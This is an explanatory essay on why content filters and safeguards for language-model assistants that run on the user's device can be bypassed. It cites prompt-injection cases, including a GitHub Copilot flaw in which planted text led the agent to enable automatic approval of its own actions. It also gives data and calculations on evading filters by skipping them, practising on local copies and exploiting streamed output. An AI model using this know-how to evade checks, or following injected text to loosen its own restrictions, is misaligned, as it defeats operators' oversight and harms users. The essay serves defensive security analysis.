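An attacker who can't run code on the device can sometimes get the assistant to act for them. Mint Security's *Beware of the tiny agents in your browser* describes two test assistants, built as Chrome extensions around the browser's on-device model, that could act in every open tab. A comment under a news article led one of them to fill in and submit a money transfer on a bank page in another tab. The same-origin policy didn't prevent this, because it restricts websites, and the user had allowed the extension to act on all of them. Because the model ran on the device, it sent nothing to Google, but the assistant still sent the bank page's contents to the attacker.

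The damage can be worse if the assistant can change the settings that restrict it. GitHub Copilot is a coding assistant whose agent mode can edit files and run commands. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (August 2025) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-53773, that let an attacker run code on the user's machine. Microsoft rated its severity at 7.8 out of 10. The user had to trigger the attack, and Microsoft knew of no real attacks that used the flaw when it released the fix in Visual Studio 2022 version 17.14.12.

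The advisory classifies the flaw as command injection but doesn't describe the steps. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains a closely related problem in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), another Microsoft editor, and credits two of the researchers named in the advisory. Copilot saved its edits to a file before VS Code asked the user to keep or undo them, and the editor reloaded some settings as soon as they changed. An attacker could put instructions in a public bug report and wait for someone to ask Copilot about it. Copilot would then edit a settings file, and the new setting would take effect before the user reviewed it. Johann Rehberger, one of the two researchers, showed that Copilot could switch on automatic approval of its own actions.

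The approval step was not tamperproof in Anderson's sense, because the program it was supposed to restrain could change the step's settings. The hotel owner could only try to evade the filter, but if an agent can edit its own restrictions, the attacker's text can bypass them.

GitHub responded by stopping the agent from editing files outside the project folder, and announced that VS Code would ask for confirmation before changes to sensitive files such as settings. These measures reduce the problem, but VS Code's current documentation warns that confirmation doesn't guarantee protection against changes made by commands or other tools, and that automatic approval modes can skip it. It also says that written instructions to the model "aren't an enforcement boundary". The developer of the travel assistant therefore has to store its list of allowed addresses where none of the assistant's tools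 can write, rather than rely on telling the assistant not to change it.

### Subresource Integrity

An attacker can also alter a filter before it reaches the user's device. Many websites load scripts from a content delivery network, a set of servers that store copies of files close to users. Anyone who breaks into the network could replace the filter with a script that approves everything.

Subresource Integrity guards against this. The website's author computes a hash of the script, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and writes it into the page next to the script's address. The browser downloads the script, computes its hash and refuses to run it if the two hashes differ. W3C's *Subresource Integrity* (2025), the draft web standard for this method, describes the aim as ensuring that a break-in at an outside service does not automatically compromise every site that uses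 its scripts.

The method relies on the browser and on the page that contains the hash. An attacker who controls the page can also change the hash. The coupon finder can leave the hash alone and change the page's text after the genuine script has loaded. The check doesn't stop the browser's owner, who can remove the hash, use a browser that doesn't check it, or run the genuine filter and ignore its result. WICG's *Signature-based Integrity*, a newer proposal, adds a signature from the script's publisher, but the browser still does the checking.

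Jena, in *VXR-Sandbox*, relies on such hashes in a filter meant to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks. The filter is a WebAssembly program that compares each prompt with a table of phrases common in attacks, such as a request to reveal hidden instructions. Each phrase has a weight, and the prompt's threat level is the highest weight among the phrases it contains:

L = max { wᵢ : phrase i appears in the prompt }

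The filter classes a prompt as a threat if its level is 7 or more on a scale of 1 to 10. A scan took 0.04 milliseconds, compared with 2.90 milliseconds for a simulated remote service. The tests measured speed but not how many attacks the filter caught.

Jena's attacker is a hostile user who types a prompt into a chat page in their own browser to get around the operator's rules, but the paper assumes that this attacker controls only the prompt. Under that assumption nobody could tamper with the filter, yet the paper lists Subresource Integrity as its defence against tampering with the WebAssembly program. Elsewhere Jena makes the narrower claim that the hashes prevent manipulation on the server or in transit, which is their purpose. Jena also concedes that users can reverse-engineer and manipulate a program in their own browser.

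The hash that the paper puts in the script tag leaves a gap even against a compromised delivery network, because it covers only the JavaScript that the tag loads. If the WebAssembly program is a separate file, the JavaScript has to check that file too.

An attacker who controls the page's JavaScript can change the prompt before it reaches the filter or the verdict after the filter returns it, however well WebAssembly isolates the filter's memory. Jena calls the boundary around that memory decisive, but it prevents neither change.

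### Placing the filter out of reach

To protect an honest user from the coupon finder or a misled agent, the developer has to put the filter where neither one's code can change it. Each placement in the table depends on different assumptions.

| Where the filter runs | What it keeps out | What must be true |
|---|---|---|
| A separate browser process, such as an extension's service worker | Scripts in web pages and other extensions | The browser has no flaw that lets them in |
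| An operating-system service | Everything that runs in the browser | The attacker has no administrator rights, and requests cannot go around the service |
| A separate account on the device | An agent or program in the user's ordinary account | The operating system enforces file permissions, and the agent cannot gain higher ones |
| A server | All code on the device | The server is secure, every request must pass through it, and the user accepts sending it the text |

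The assumption about browser flaws can fail. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2026-0628, that let an extension with basic permissions hijack the Gemini panel in Chrome and reach the user's camera, microphone and local files. The panel was part of the browser, so a filter built into the browser could have a similar weakness.

Another option is to confine the agent instead of moving the filter. GitHub recommends running it in a container (an isolated environment on the same machine) or on a separate machine in the cloud. The agent then can't rewrite settings on the laptop unless somebody has shared them with it. But according to VS Code's documentation, the editor's sandbox covers only some of the agent's tools and allows outgoing network connections by default. An agent in the cloud can still change any outside service that its session can access.

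Moving a filter does not fix a faulty rule. VS Code used to check web addresses against a trusted list by matching patterns instead of working out which site each address led to. GitHub's researcher found that a hostile address could pass by including a trusted name elsewhere in its text. The travel assistant's guard would need to avoid the same mistake wherever it ran.

The filter also needs to receive what the traveller wrote. If the traveller types a passport number into a box on a web page, the coupon finder can read it before any filter removes it. A panel that belongs to the travel extension avoids this, because other extensions can't read it. The assistant should use the same panel to show a room's price and ask for confirmation, since the coupon finder could change a price on the hotel's page.

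The coupon finder can still write an injection into every hotel page the traveller opens, whereas previously only a hotel's owner could write one into that hotel's pages. But as long as the coupon finder cannot access the travel extension's own code, the injection must still get past both the filter and the guard.

An attacker with administrator rights can replace the browser, stop the operating-system service and change the permissions on every account. Without hardware isolation, only the filter on the server remains out of the attacker's reach. That filter can reject forbidden requests, but it can't distinguish acceptable requests made by the user from those made by the attacker's program.

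## Why a hostile user can skip a filter in front of a server's model

So far, the traveller has wanted the filter to work. Suppose instead that the traveller wants free school essays, which the travel extension's topic filter rejects. The large model runs on the operator's server, whose only information about the traveller's laptop comes from the messages it receives, so the server cannot check whether a request passed through the filter. The filter therefore gives the operator no guarantee about which requests reach the model.

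### The basic result

When the traveller types a prompt x, the genuine extension runs the filter F. If F accepts x, the extension sends the server a message M(x), which contains the prompt and anything else the extension adds, such as a login token or a note that the filter approved the prompt. If F rejects x, the extension sends nothing. The server may run its own check, G, on the message, and it then passes the prompt to the model only if G accepts.

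The proof needs two assumptions:

- The server learns about the client only from the messages it receives and when they arrive.
- The user's device holds everything needed to produce M(x), and the user can make use of it.

With the genuine extension, a prompt reaches the model under this condition:

F(x) = accept and G(M(x)) = accept

A hostile user can modify the extension so that it never runs F and sends M(x) for every prompt. The condition is then:

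G(M(x)) = accept

F no longer appears in this condition, so exactly the same prompts can reach the model as if the extension had no filter.

A more sophisticated server can't prevent this. If F rejects an essay request x, a slightly different filter could have accepted it. The genuine extension with that filter would send M(x), the same message the modified extension sends, so any procedure on the server treats the two identically. If the server measures how long the client takes, the modified extension can wait a few milliseconds before sending. The server could determine that F would have rejected the prompt, but only by running the filter on the server, in which case G protects the operator and F on the client still adds nothing.

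Making F more accurate therefore does not help against this user. The note of approval does not help either, because the modified extension can write the same note. A login does not help because it identifies the account, not the program that composed the message. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) analyses the design of such systems, without attacking one, and also concludes that a request from a modified client arrives well formed and authenticated.

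The second assumption fails if part of the message must come from something the user cannot control. Attestation, a signed statement about which software is running, is based on this idea. A hostile user who skips the filter may still not get their essay, because the model may refuse or G may reject the request.

### Restrictions in Android apps

Many developers rely on the client anyway. *LM-Scout* (Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues, 2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models. The researchers fully controlled the phone and could read and change the traffic between each app and its servers. They bypassed at least one restriction in 127 apps (70 percent). That total includes jailbreaks and other wording tricks, which can work wherever a filter runs, so the restrictions in the table are a better test of the basic result.

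| Restriction | Apps that used it | Apps where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A separate moderation model | 8 | 4 |
| A limit on the length of the prompt | 68 | 63 |
| A limit on the length of the answer, sent by the app as a setting | 13 | 13 |
| Showing only part of the answer to users who have not paid | 6 | 6 |

In the four apps whose moderation failed, the app sent the prompt to a moderation model on a server, received the verdict and then decided whether to forward the prompt to the main model. The user couldn't tamper with the moderation model but could bypass its verdict, because the app that acted on it ran on the user's phone.

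The five apps whose prompt limits held all checked the length on the server. In the other 63, only the text box enforced the limit. Another app advertised fewer free queries than its server allowed, and its developer told the researchers that they were experimenting with the number. A user who modifies that app gains the extra queries. Similarly, if any client-side filter F is stricter than the server's check G, a user who modifies the client gains whatever F rejects and G accepts.

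In 25 apps, developers had tried to make the app's messages hard to imitate by having code on the phone encode the requests or compute a token from the query and the time. For 11 of these apps, Ibrahim and colleagues had the app's own code produce the tokens, without working out how it did so. The second assumption is therefore only that the user can make use of what is on the device, since a hostile user doesn't need to find a secret key if they can run the program that holds it.

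Another 11 apps sent requests directly to an outside model provider and exposed the operator's access credentials. Anyone who copies these credentials can use the model without the app while the operator pays. The operator can't repeat the filter on its own server, because the requests never reach that server.

None of this requires much skill. Ibrahim and colleagues built a program that looks for these weaknesses automatically and ran it on 2,950 apps. For 120 of them, it produced a working script that queried the model without the app. The true number of vulnerable apps is probably higher, because most of the program's failures came from not finding the screen where the app used its model. When the researchers found that screen by hand for 40 apps, the program succeeded on 18 more.

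The study doesn't show how well heavily protected apps resist attack. Ibrahim and colleagues left out 11 apps that detected tampering and 12 that required payment, and they only partly analysed others. After they reported their findings, developers improved the security of 16 apps. One developer overlooked the researchers' e-mail for months and replied after an attack had cost the business money.

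### Output that arrives before the verdict

If the extension checks the model's answers on the laptop, the text is already there when the filter checks it, so the filter controls only what the genuine extension displays. All six apps that showed part of an answer failed because the server had sent the whole answer and the app hid the rest.

Moving the output filter to the server doesn't solve the problem if the text still reaches the user before the filter has checked it. Chatbots usually stream an answer, sending it in small pieces while the model is still generating the rest. A server can therefore send most of an answer before its filter flags anything.

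Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues measured how much text escapes in this way. They presented their study, *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, at the network security conference NDSS in February 2026. It covered Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese law requires chatbot services to block certain political content, so these operators have a strong reason to make their filters work.

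The researchers wrote 80 politically sensitive queries with three experts on Chinese censorship and prepared each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Between 9 and 16 March 2025, an automated browser typed each of the 240 versions into a new chat five times per service. The researchers recorded what the page displayed and decrypted the traffic that reached the browser. If the traffic contained an answer but the page displayed an error, the service had sent text that it meant to block.

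All five services blocked some queries at the input stage, before any search or answer, and others at the output stage, after the answer had begun to arrive. Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some queries after searching the web but before answering. Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped before sending any search results.

| Service | Versions blocked at least once, of 240 | Most common stage, by share of the service's blocks | How much of an output-blocked answer had reached the client |
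|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output, 79% | All of it |
| Kimi | 117 | Output, 53% | Some, but clearly less than a full answer |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output, 62% | Nearly all |
| Qwen | 62 | Input, 74% | Nearly all |
| Doubao | 14 | Input, 89% | Not compared, because it blocked so little output |

Baidu-Chat comes closest to a client-side output filter. The server sent the complete answer, and the page cut it off, sometimes after a word or two. DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi stopped sending the answer and replaced the text on the screen with an error message. The evidence that nearly all of an answer arrived before it was blocked is indirect, because Ablove and colleagues compared the average length of blocked answers with that of successful ones and can't know how long a blocked answer would have become. DeepSeek's blocked answers varied a lot in length, so some must have stopped much earlier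 than the average suggests.

The browser also received links to search results when a service blocked a query only after searching. Kimi returned 27 links per query on average, Baidu-Chat 23.6 and DeepSeek 18. In their conference slides, Ablove and colleagues traced one query about mass surveillance in China. The client received links to relevant sources and much of an answer before an error message replaced it.

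Input blocking was much more consistent than output blocking. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a query at the input stage once, it did so in all five tests. (Baidu-Chat blocked at that stage only once in the whole study.) Of the 349 cases in which a service blocked a query's output at least once, only 29 were blocked in all five tests. The paper's breakdown by service adds up to 32, but both figures are below 10 percent.

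This difference makes sense because repeating a query gives an input filter the same text but gives an output filter a new answer. DeepSeek consistently blocked its answers to the question of who leads China, since any correct answer names Xi Jinping. For most other queries, only some answers contained the forbidden material. A hostile user can therefore sometimes get past an output filter just by repeating the query.

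These results describe one week in 2025. Ablove and colleagues note that all five services changed during that year and the leaks may not last. An operator can close them by waiting for the verdict before sending the text. Chinese services had already made a similar move with older software. Ablove and colleagues recount that researchers in 2011 found that TOM-Skype, the main version of Skype in China, filtered keywords mostly on the client, while later work on WeChat found more complex filtering on the server.

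Hiding a moderation verdict also does not prevent the check. *ChatGPT DeMod* describes a browser script that hides the results of ChatGPT's moderation from the user, but 4as, who wrote it, says the moderation system still receives the messages.

### Repeating the check on the server

The operator can fix this by running the filter again on its own server, so that G in the proof applies the same test as F. A prompt then reaches the model only if the filter accepts it, whatever the client does. The server must also hold the model's output until the filter accepts it. This guarantees only that the filter accepted the text, so a hostile user can still look for a wording that it wrongly accepts. Ablove and colleagues found such wordings for every query that the five services' input and output filters had blocked.

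The server has to check exactly what the model will read. If it checks the prompt but lets the client supply the model's standing instructions, a modified client can change them. Ibrahim and colleagues found 24 apps that added these instructions on the phone, and could read the instructions in 22. They recommend that the app send only the user's query and that the server add the instructions, set the length limits and cut the answer if necessary. MITRE advises managing trust in one place, so that a programmer is less likely to forget the check on one route to the server.

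A server-side check can reduce privacy, though often by less than it appears. The travel assistant's model already reads every prompt on the operator's server, so repeating the topic check there gives the operator no new text. If the operator buys the check from another company, that company also reads the prompts. Repeating the passport filter on the server would defeat its purpose, which is to keep passport numbers from the operator. The operator also has no need to repeat it, since a traveller who disables it exposes only the data they choose to type. The operator should therefore repeat only the checks that protect the operator.

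Delay matters most when filtering output. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Amazon's cloud service can filter a streamed answer. In synchronous mode, the default, the server holds each part of the answer until the filter has scanned it, which adds some delay. In asynchronous mode, the server sends each part immediately and scans in the background, so the user may receive forbidden text before the filter stops the rest. Asynchronous mode also can't mask private data. A server that must withhold text from a hostile user therefore needs synchronous mode.

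Even that mode can release the beginning of an answer that the filter later rejects. An answer may become recognisably forbidden only in its fourth part, when the user already has the first three. To prevent this, the server has to hold the whole answer until the filter has checked it. If the model takes 20 seconds to write a long itinerary, every traveller, honest or hostile, waits 20 seconds plus the time for the check before seeing any of it.

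The server also has to do the computing that the client-side filter was supposed to save. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, which announces models that judge content against a written policy, reports that safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of computing in some recent launches. That figure is a maximum, and OpenAI screens for far more serious misuse than free essays. According to OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, checks of this kind can take a lot of time and computing, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still be more accurate.

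OpenAI reduces the cost by using small, fast classifiers to find content in areas such as biology and self-harm, and a slower reasoning model to review what they find. The operator of the travel assistant could likewise use a cheap topic classifier, with a larger model only for doubtful cases.

### What the operator still gains

A client-side filter can still help the operator with users who don't try to bypass it, which is probably most of them. Many disallowed requests are made by accident or out of curiosity. A traveller might paste an essay question into the wrong window, or ask for a poem to see whether the assistant writes them, and the filter can correct them immediately.

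Suppose that users attempt 10,000 disallowed requests in a month, that 95 percent come from unmodified clients, and that the filter catches 80 percent of the requests it examines. The filter then stops 0.95 × 0.80 = 76 percent of all disallowed requests, but none of those from modified clients. The table also shows what happens if the server runs the same filter again, on the generous assumption that it catches 80 percent of the hostile users' requests as well.

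| | Unmodified clients | Modified clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed requests attempted | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Stopped on the device | 7,600 | 0 | 7,600 |
| Reach the server | 1,900 | 500 | 2,400 |
| Stopped by the same filter on the server | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Reach the model | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

A 76 percent fall is useful if the operator mainly wants fewer disallowed requests, but it is a poor measure of how much harm the filter prevents. The people who sent the 500 requests from modified clients went to some trouble to do so, and if a few of them cause most of the damage, the client-side filter won't prevent most of it. Even a perfect client-side filter would reduce disallowed requests by only 95 percent, because modified clients would still skip it.

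The share of disallowed requests that the filter removes can fall even if the filter doesn't change. If m is the share of these requests that come from modified clients and c is the filter's catch rate, the filter removes (1 − m) × c of them. Once somebody publishes a modified extension that anyone can install, m may rise quickly. If m reaches 50 percent, a filter with an 80 percent catch rate removes only 40 percent of disallowed requests. The operator therefore can't measure the benefit once and assume that it will last.

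How much computing the client-side filter saves depends on whether the server has its own check. If it has none, each request stopped on the device saves a run of the large model. If the server repeats the filter, it would have rejected those 7,600 requests anyway, so the client-side copy saves only 7,600 runs of the filter. That saving may be close to nothing if the filter is a list of keywords, but it could be significant if the server uses a slow reasoning model. The operator should weigh the saving against the harmless requests that the filter wrongly rejects, a problem that affects only users who left the filter in place.

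Running the filter in both places also makes it easier to detect modified clients. In the example, the server rejects 400 requests, all from modified clients, because a genuine client would have stopped them on the device. Without the client-side copy, the server would reject 8,000 requests, and only one in twenty would come from a modified client. A hostile user can avoid being detected this way only by sending requests that the filter accepts.

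The alarm is less reliable in practice. Some travellers will have an old version of the extension with an older filter, and a learned filter may give slightly different scores on different hardware, so a genuine client will occasionally send something that the server rejects. The operator can reduce these false alarms by having the extension report its version and by ignoring borderline scores. Blocking the account may achieve little if accounts are free. Ibrahim and colleagues got around payment limits in 95 of 115 apps, in some cases because the server issued a new guest token whenever they asked.

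A modified client does not prove that the traveller is hostile, because the coupon finder could have written the request. The operator can safely reject the request either way, but it should warn the traveller about the possible break-in before closing the account.

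## What an attacker learns from having a copy of the filter

Suppose the operator now runs the topic filter on its own server and blocks every request that fails. The traveller who wants a free essay can no longer get one by skipping the filter on the laptop. They have to evade the server's filter by finding a wording that it accepts and that still produces an essay. They can test wordings on the copy of the filter inside the extension. The hotel owner can test an injection the same way before putting it on the booking page.

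### Practising on a copy

When the filter runs on the server, every attempt is recorded under the traveller's account, and the operator can limit the attempts or close the account. The traveller learns only whether each request went through. When the filter runs on the laptop, the traveller can run it as often as they like without anyone else finding out. If one run takes a tenth of a second, the laptop can test 36,000 wordings in an hour. Obfuscation may make the filter's code harder to read, but the traveller can test wordings without reading the code.

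An attacker with white-box access also gets the filter's scores and gradients. Most learned filters calculate a score, such as a 97 percent probability that a request is off topic, and reject the request if the score is above a threshold. An attacker who can see the score can keep any change in wording that lowers it and discard the rest, whereas rejections alone don't show whether a new wording came close to passing.

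A gradient shows how the score would move if each part of the input changed slightly. Developers use gradients in training to adjust a filter's weights, and an attacker can use them to adjust the input while the weights stay fixed. This is harder with text than with images because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, so the attacker has to convert the change into real words and test them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, used gradients to choose word substitutions that would make filters for toxic language misjudge a text. The attack succeeded 80.5 percent of the time against Llama Guard 2, a safety filter from Meta with 8 billion weights. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, used gradients to alter harmless pictures too slightly for people to notice, and four safety filters then rejected the pictures 78 to 84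 percent of the time.

An attacker who can see a filter's confidence scores may not need its gradients. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested four filters that detect prompt injection, using simulated office and travel tasks. Their attack program wrote an injection, tried it on the protected assistant, and used the result to write better ones, with up to 800 tries per task. After each try, it received the filter's verdict and confidence score. For an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table compares the results with those of a fixed injection that came with the test tasks.

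| Filter | Success of the fixed injection | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries before the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed injection every time, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 71 percent of tasks. PIGuard and Protect AI also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completed from 74 to 39 percent, so PIGuard's better resistance came with a large loss of usefulness. The medians leave out tasks where the attack never succeeded, but they suggest that a filter forces the attacker to make only a few dozen more tries. Those extra tries matter little on a laptop, but they could be a serious obstacle on a server that closes accounts.

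The study doesn't show how much the scores contributed, because Nasr and colleagues did not run the same attack without them. People can succeed without scores, as a competition with more than 500 participants showed. The participants did not know whether a filter was present, yet at least one person succeeded in each scenario used to compare them with the automated attack. But the automated attack didn't use the filters' weights or gradients, and an attacker with a copy of a client-side filter could use both as well as the scores.

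An attack with much less information is possible but needs far more tries. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2026, describes an automated attack on two server-side filters that revealed only whether they had blocked a request. It reports about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's filter and 800,000 against OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The queries cost only about $330 and $210, but AISI used accounts that were exempt from bans and says an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. An attacker running a local copy of the filter has no account to be banned, and 660,000 runs at a tenth of a second each would take about 18 hours.

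### The arithmetic of a ban

To see how much a copy can help, suppose first that the traveller has no copy and tries wordings directly on the server. Each wording passes with probability p, and after each failure the operator bans the account with probability b. Let S be the probability that the traveller succeeds before a ban.

The first try succeeds with chance p. With chance (1 − p)(1 − b), the traveller fails but keeps the account, and is then in the same position as at the start. So:

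S = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)S

Solving for S gives:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If, for example, p = 0.001 and b = 0.2, then S is 0.001 / 0.2008, or about 0.5 percent. The right values depend on the filter, the request and the operator's policy.

Now give the traveller a copy with the same p. The chance that at least one of n wordings passes the copy is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5,000 tries this comes to about 99.3 percent, and the tries take a little over eight minutes at a tenth of a second each. If the server runs an identical filter, any wording that passes on the laptop also passes on the server. The traveller submits only that wording, so the server never records a rejection. The operator's alarm for modified clients also does not go off, because it depends on requests that the genuine extension would have blocked.

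If the server runs a different filter, the wording may fail there. An input transfers if somebody found it against one filter and it also passes another. Suppose that wordings transfer with probability t = 0.3. The traveller now submits only wordings that have already passed the copy, so t replaces p in the formula:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 68 percent

The copy raises the chance of success from 0.5 percent to 68 percent, even though most of the wordings found with it fail on the server. If accounts are free, the traveller can start again after each ban. They would need about 200 accounts on average without the copy, and one or two with it.

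This calculation assumes that every wording has the same chance of passing, regardless of how earlier ones fared, and that every failure carries the same risk of a ban. It also assumes that the traveller never runs out of wordings that pass the copy. But 5,000 tries produce only about five such wordings on average, which lowers the 68 percent to about 61 percent. Another 5,000 tries raise it to 67 percent.

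The assumption that wordings transfer independently matters more. Wordings from one search tend to resemble each other, so if the server rejects the first, it will probably reject the second. In the extreme case, where all of them transfer or none do, the traveller's chance is 30 percent, which is still about sixty times the chance without a copy.

### How often evasions transfer

The copy helps the attacker whenever the transfer rate, t, is greater than p, the success rate per attempt without the copy. If p is 0.1 percent, even a transfer rate of 1 percent raises the chance of success before a ban from 0.5 percent to almost 5 percent. A study that finds low transfer therefore doesn't show that shipping the filter is harmless.

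Furniturewala and Zubiaga's study is the closest match to the operator's situation. They altered texts until small toxicity classifiers misjudged them, then gave the altered texts to Llama Guard 2. In one dataset, Llama Guard 2 also misjudged 31 to 42 percent of the toxic texts. The overall rate was only 8 to 15 percent, but that includes harmless texts altered to look toxic, which don't help an attacker evade a filter.

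In a second dataset, of rude and offensive comments, the rate was 1.8 to 3.1 percent. This low rate is not reassuring, because the study counted an altered text as a transfer only if Llama Guard 2 had classified the original correctly. Llama Guard 2 flagged only about 6.5 percent of the toxic comments, since its rules do not cover ordinary rudeness, so most of them would have passed without any alteration.

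*Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) measured how often attacks transfer between language models that grade other models' answers, a job similar to a filter's. Attacks built against one open model, whose weights anybody can download, worked on another open model 50 to 63 percent of the time and on the most capable commercial models 22 to 35 percent of the time. *JailBound* (2026) found a similar pattern with jailbreaks, which target the chatbot instead of a filter. Jailbreaks found on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights worked on seven smaller open models 24 to 50 percent of the time, and they worked least often on closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

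The last column of the table gives the formula's results for these rates, with b = 0.2. The results are a rough guide because the studies used different tasks and counted transfer differently.

| Study | Attack built on | Tested on | Transfer rate | Success before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniturewala and Zubiaga, toxic texts in the first dataset | Small toxicity classifiers | Llama Guard 2 | 31–42% | 69–78% |
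| *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* | An open judge model | Another open judge model | 50–63% | 84–89% |
| The same study | An open judge model | A leading commercial model | 22–35% | 59–73% |
| *JailBound* | An open chat model | Smaller open chat models | 24–50% | 61–83% |

So the illustrative rate of 30 percent is reasonable for text, but the rate for a particular pair of filters could be far from it. An operator can measure the rate for its own pair by attacking the filter it ships and running the resulting inputs through the filter on its server.

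Text that gets one request past the filter may also work on others. *AnchorRep* (2026) found that text added to one forbidden request to get it past a chat model's training also worked on other forbidden requests 51.3 percent of the time. If topic filters behave similarly, the attacker won't need to search for new text for every request.

### One exposed copy and many devices

A hostile traveller uses a copy of the filter to practise getting past the server. The hotel owner wants to get a page past the copies on other travellers' laptops, which are usually identical to the one the owner can install at home. If the filter always gives the same verdict on the same page, any page that gets past the owner's copy will also get past every identical copy.

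Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, studied this problem with image classifiers. In their scenario, an attacker extracts the model from an app on one device, uses it to alter images, and shows those images to the same app on other devices. Extraction is realistic. A 2026 survey of AI on phones, also titled *SoK*, reports that an attacker can recover the whole model by reverse-engineering the app or copying the device's memory.

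Zhang and colleagues compared several defences, including their own, VeilNN, which gives each user a different variant of the model. It inserts extra parts, splits and merges layers, and slightly changes the weights, so the variants agree on most ordinary images but make different mistakes. The table shows the share of attacks from one device that failed on others. Each range runs from the strongest attack tested to the weakest.

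| Defence | Attacks stopped |
|---|---|
| Training the shared model on examples of attacks | 0% |
| Adding randomness to the shared model | At most 5%, and under 1% if the attacker tried ten times |
| Retraining a separate model for each device | 30–44% |
| A VeilNN variant for each device | 35–57% |

At the recommended settings, VeilNN stopped an average of 49 percent of attacks across five attack methods, so about half still transferred. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.3 percent, although the paper also reports a drop of less than 2.5 percent for almost the same settings.

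The success rate also depended on which model the attacker had. An attacker with the original model, from which VeilNN made all the variants, succeeded on users' devices 80 percent of the time. An attacker with only one user's variant succeeded on other variants 46 percent of the time and on the original 42 percent.

That last figure applies to an operator that keeps the original filter on its server and ships only variants. With a transfer rate of 42 percent, a hostile traveller has a 78 percent chance of success before a ban, under the earlier assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also warn that someone who collects variants from several devices may be able to reconstruct the original. These results are for images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, so the percentages may not hold for text.

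### Two precedents

Client-side filters had this problem long before language models. The keyword filter in TOM-Skype, the Chinese version of Skype, downloaded its list of forbidden words in encrypted form but had to decrypt it on the user's computer. In 2011, Jeffrey Knockel, Jedidiah Crandall and Jared Saia recovered the lists by studying the program. A keyword list is the easiest filter to evade once someone has a copy, because users who know the forbidden words can choose others without trial and error.

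Learned filters have done little better. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud with a database of known child sexual abuse images. A neural network on the phone, NeuralHash, would reduce each photo to a short fingerprint that small edits were not supposed to change. The network was already in released iPhone software. Within weeks a developer had extracted it, and others had made unrelated images with matching fingerprints.

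In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022), Lukas Struppek and colleagues then showed that an attacker could use gradients to alter a photo slightly and change its fingerprint, which would let a known image through. Ordinary edits sometimes had the same effect. That year, Shubham Jain, Ana-Maria Crețu and Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye tested other fingerprinting methods proposed for such scanning. Their attack required no knowledge of the methods' internal workings, and more than 99.9 percent of the images they altered escaped detection.

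Apple had planned a second, independent fingerprint check on its server, but only for photos that NeuralHash had already matched. That check would have caught innocent images altered to cause a false match, but not forbidden images that evaded NeuralHash, because the server would never have examined them. To stop evasion, a second filter has to examine everything the first one accepts. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022, though it now ships filters for language models on its devices.

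### Making the copy less useful

The operator can run a different filter on the server and keep that one private. This is probably the best available measure, because fewer of the inputs that get past the client-side filter will also get past the server's, and the attacker must risk an account ban whenever they want to learn something about the server's filter. It works better if the two filters have little in common. If the operator adapts both from the same public model, they may make the same mistakes.

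Nasr and colleagues warn that stacking filters doesn't solve the underlying problem, and report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several. Their attacker, however, could keep querying the protected system without being banned. If there are two filters and an attacker has a copy of only the client-side one, they can test that copy freely but must risk a ban to learn about the other. The stack therefore helps mainly by making the second filter harder to learn about, and it helps less if new accounts are free.

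Using different filters on the client and server makes modified clients harder to detect, because honest travellers will regularly send requests that the client accepts and the server rejects. The operator can solve this by running both filters on the server. If a request fails the shipped filter, somebody has probably altered the extension. If it passes the shipped filter but fails the private one, the request may be honest, but a series of such requests from one account suggests that someone is testing wordings on a copy of the shipped filter and submitting those that pass. AISI recommends this sort of monitoring, which looks for patterns across many requests instead of judging each one alone.

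Training can also make a model less susceptible to reused attacks. *AnchorRep* presents a training method that reduced the success rate from 51.3 to 1.8 percent when attack text from one request was reused on another. But this figure measures reuse between requests, not transfer between filters, and an attacker who knows about the training may search for other attacks.

Frequent updates help against attacks already in circulation. If a website publishes a wording that gets essays past the filter, the operator can add it to the training data and release a new version. Updates help much less against someone willing to search again. Hostile users receive the new filter too, and in the illustrative calculation they need only minutes to find a wording that passes it. Researchers likewise followed TOM-Skype's keyword lists through successive updates. Frequent updates are more useful for the private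 filter on the server, because the operator can change it without giving anybody a copy.

A randomised filter may give different verdicts on the same text, for example by examining a different selection of words each time. This is a weak defence on a laptop, because the traveller can run each wording through the filter a hundred times and submit the one that passes most often. Randomness is a stronger defence on the server, where every rejection carries a risk for the traveller. But a wording that passes 90 times out of 100 on the laptop is still likely to pass on the server if the server's filter makes random choices in the same way.

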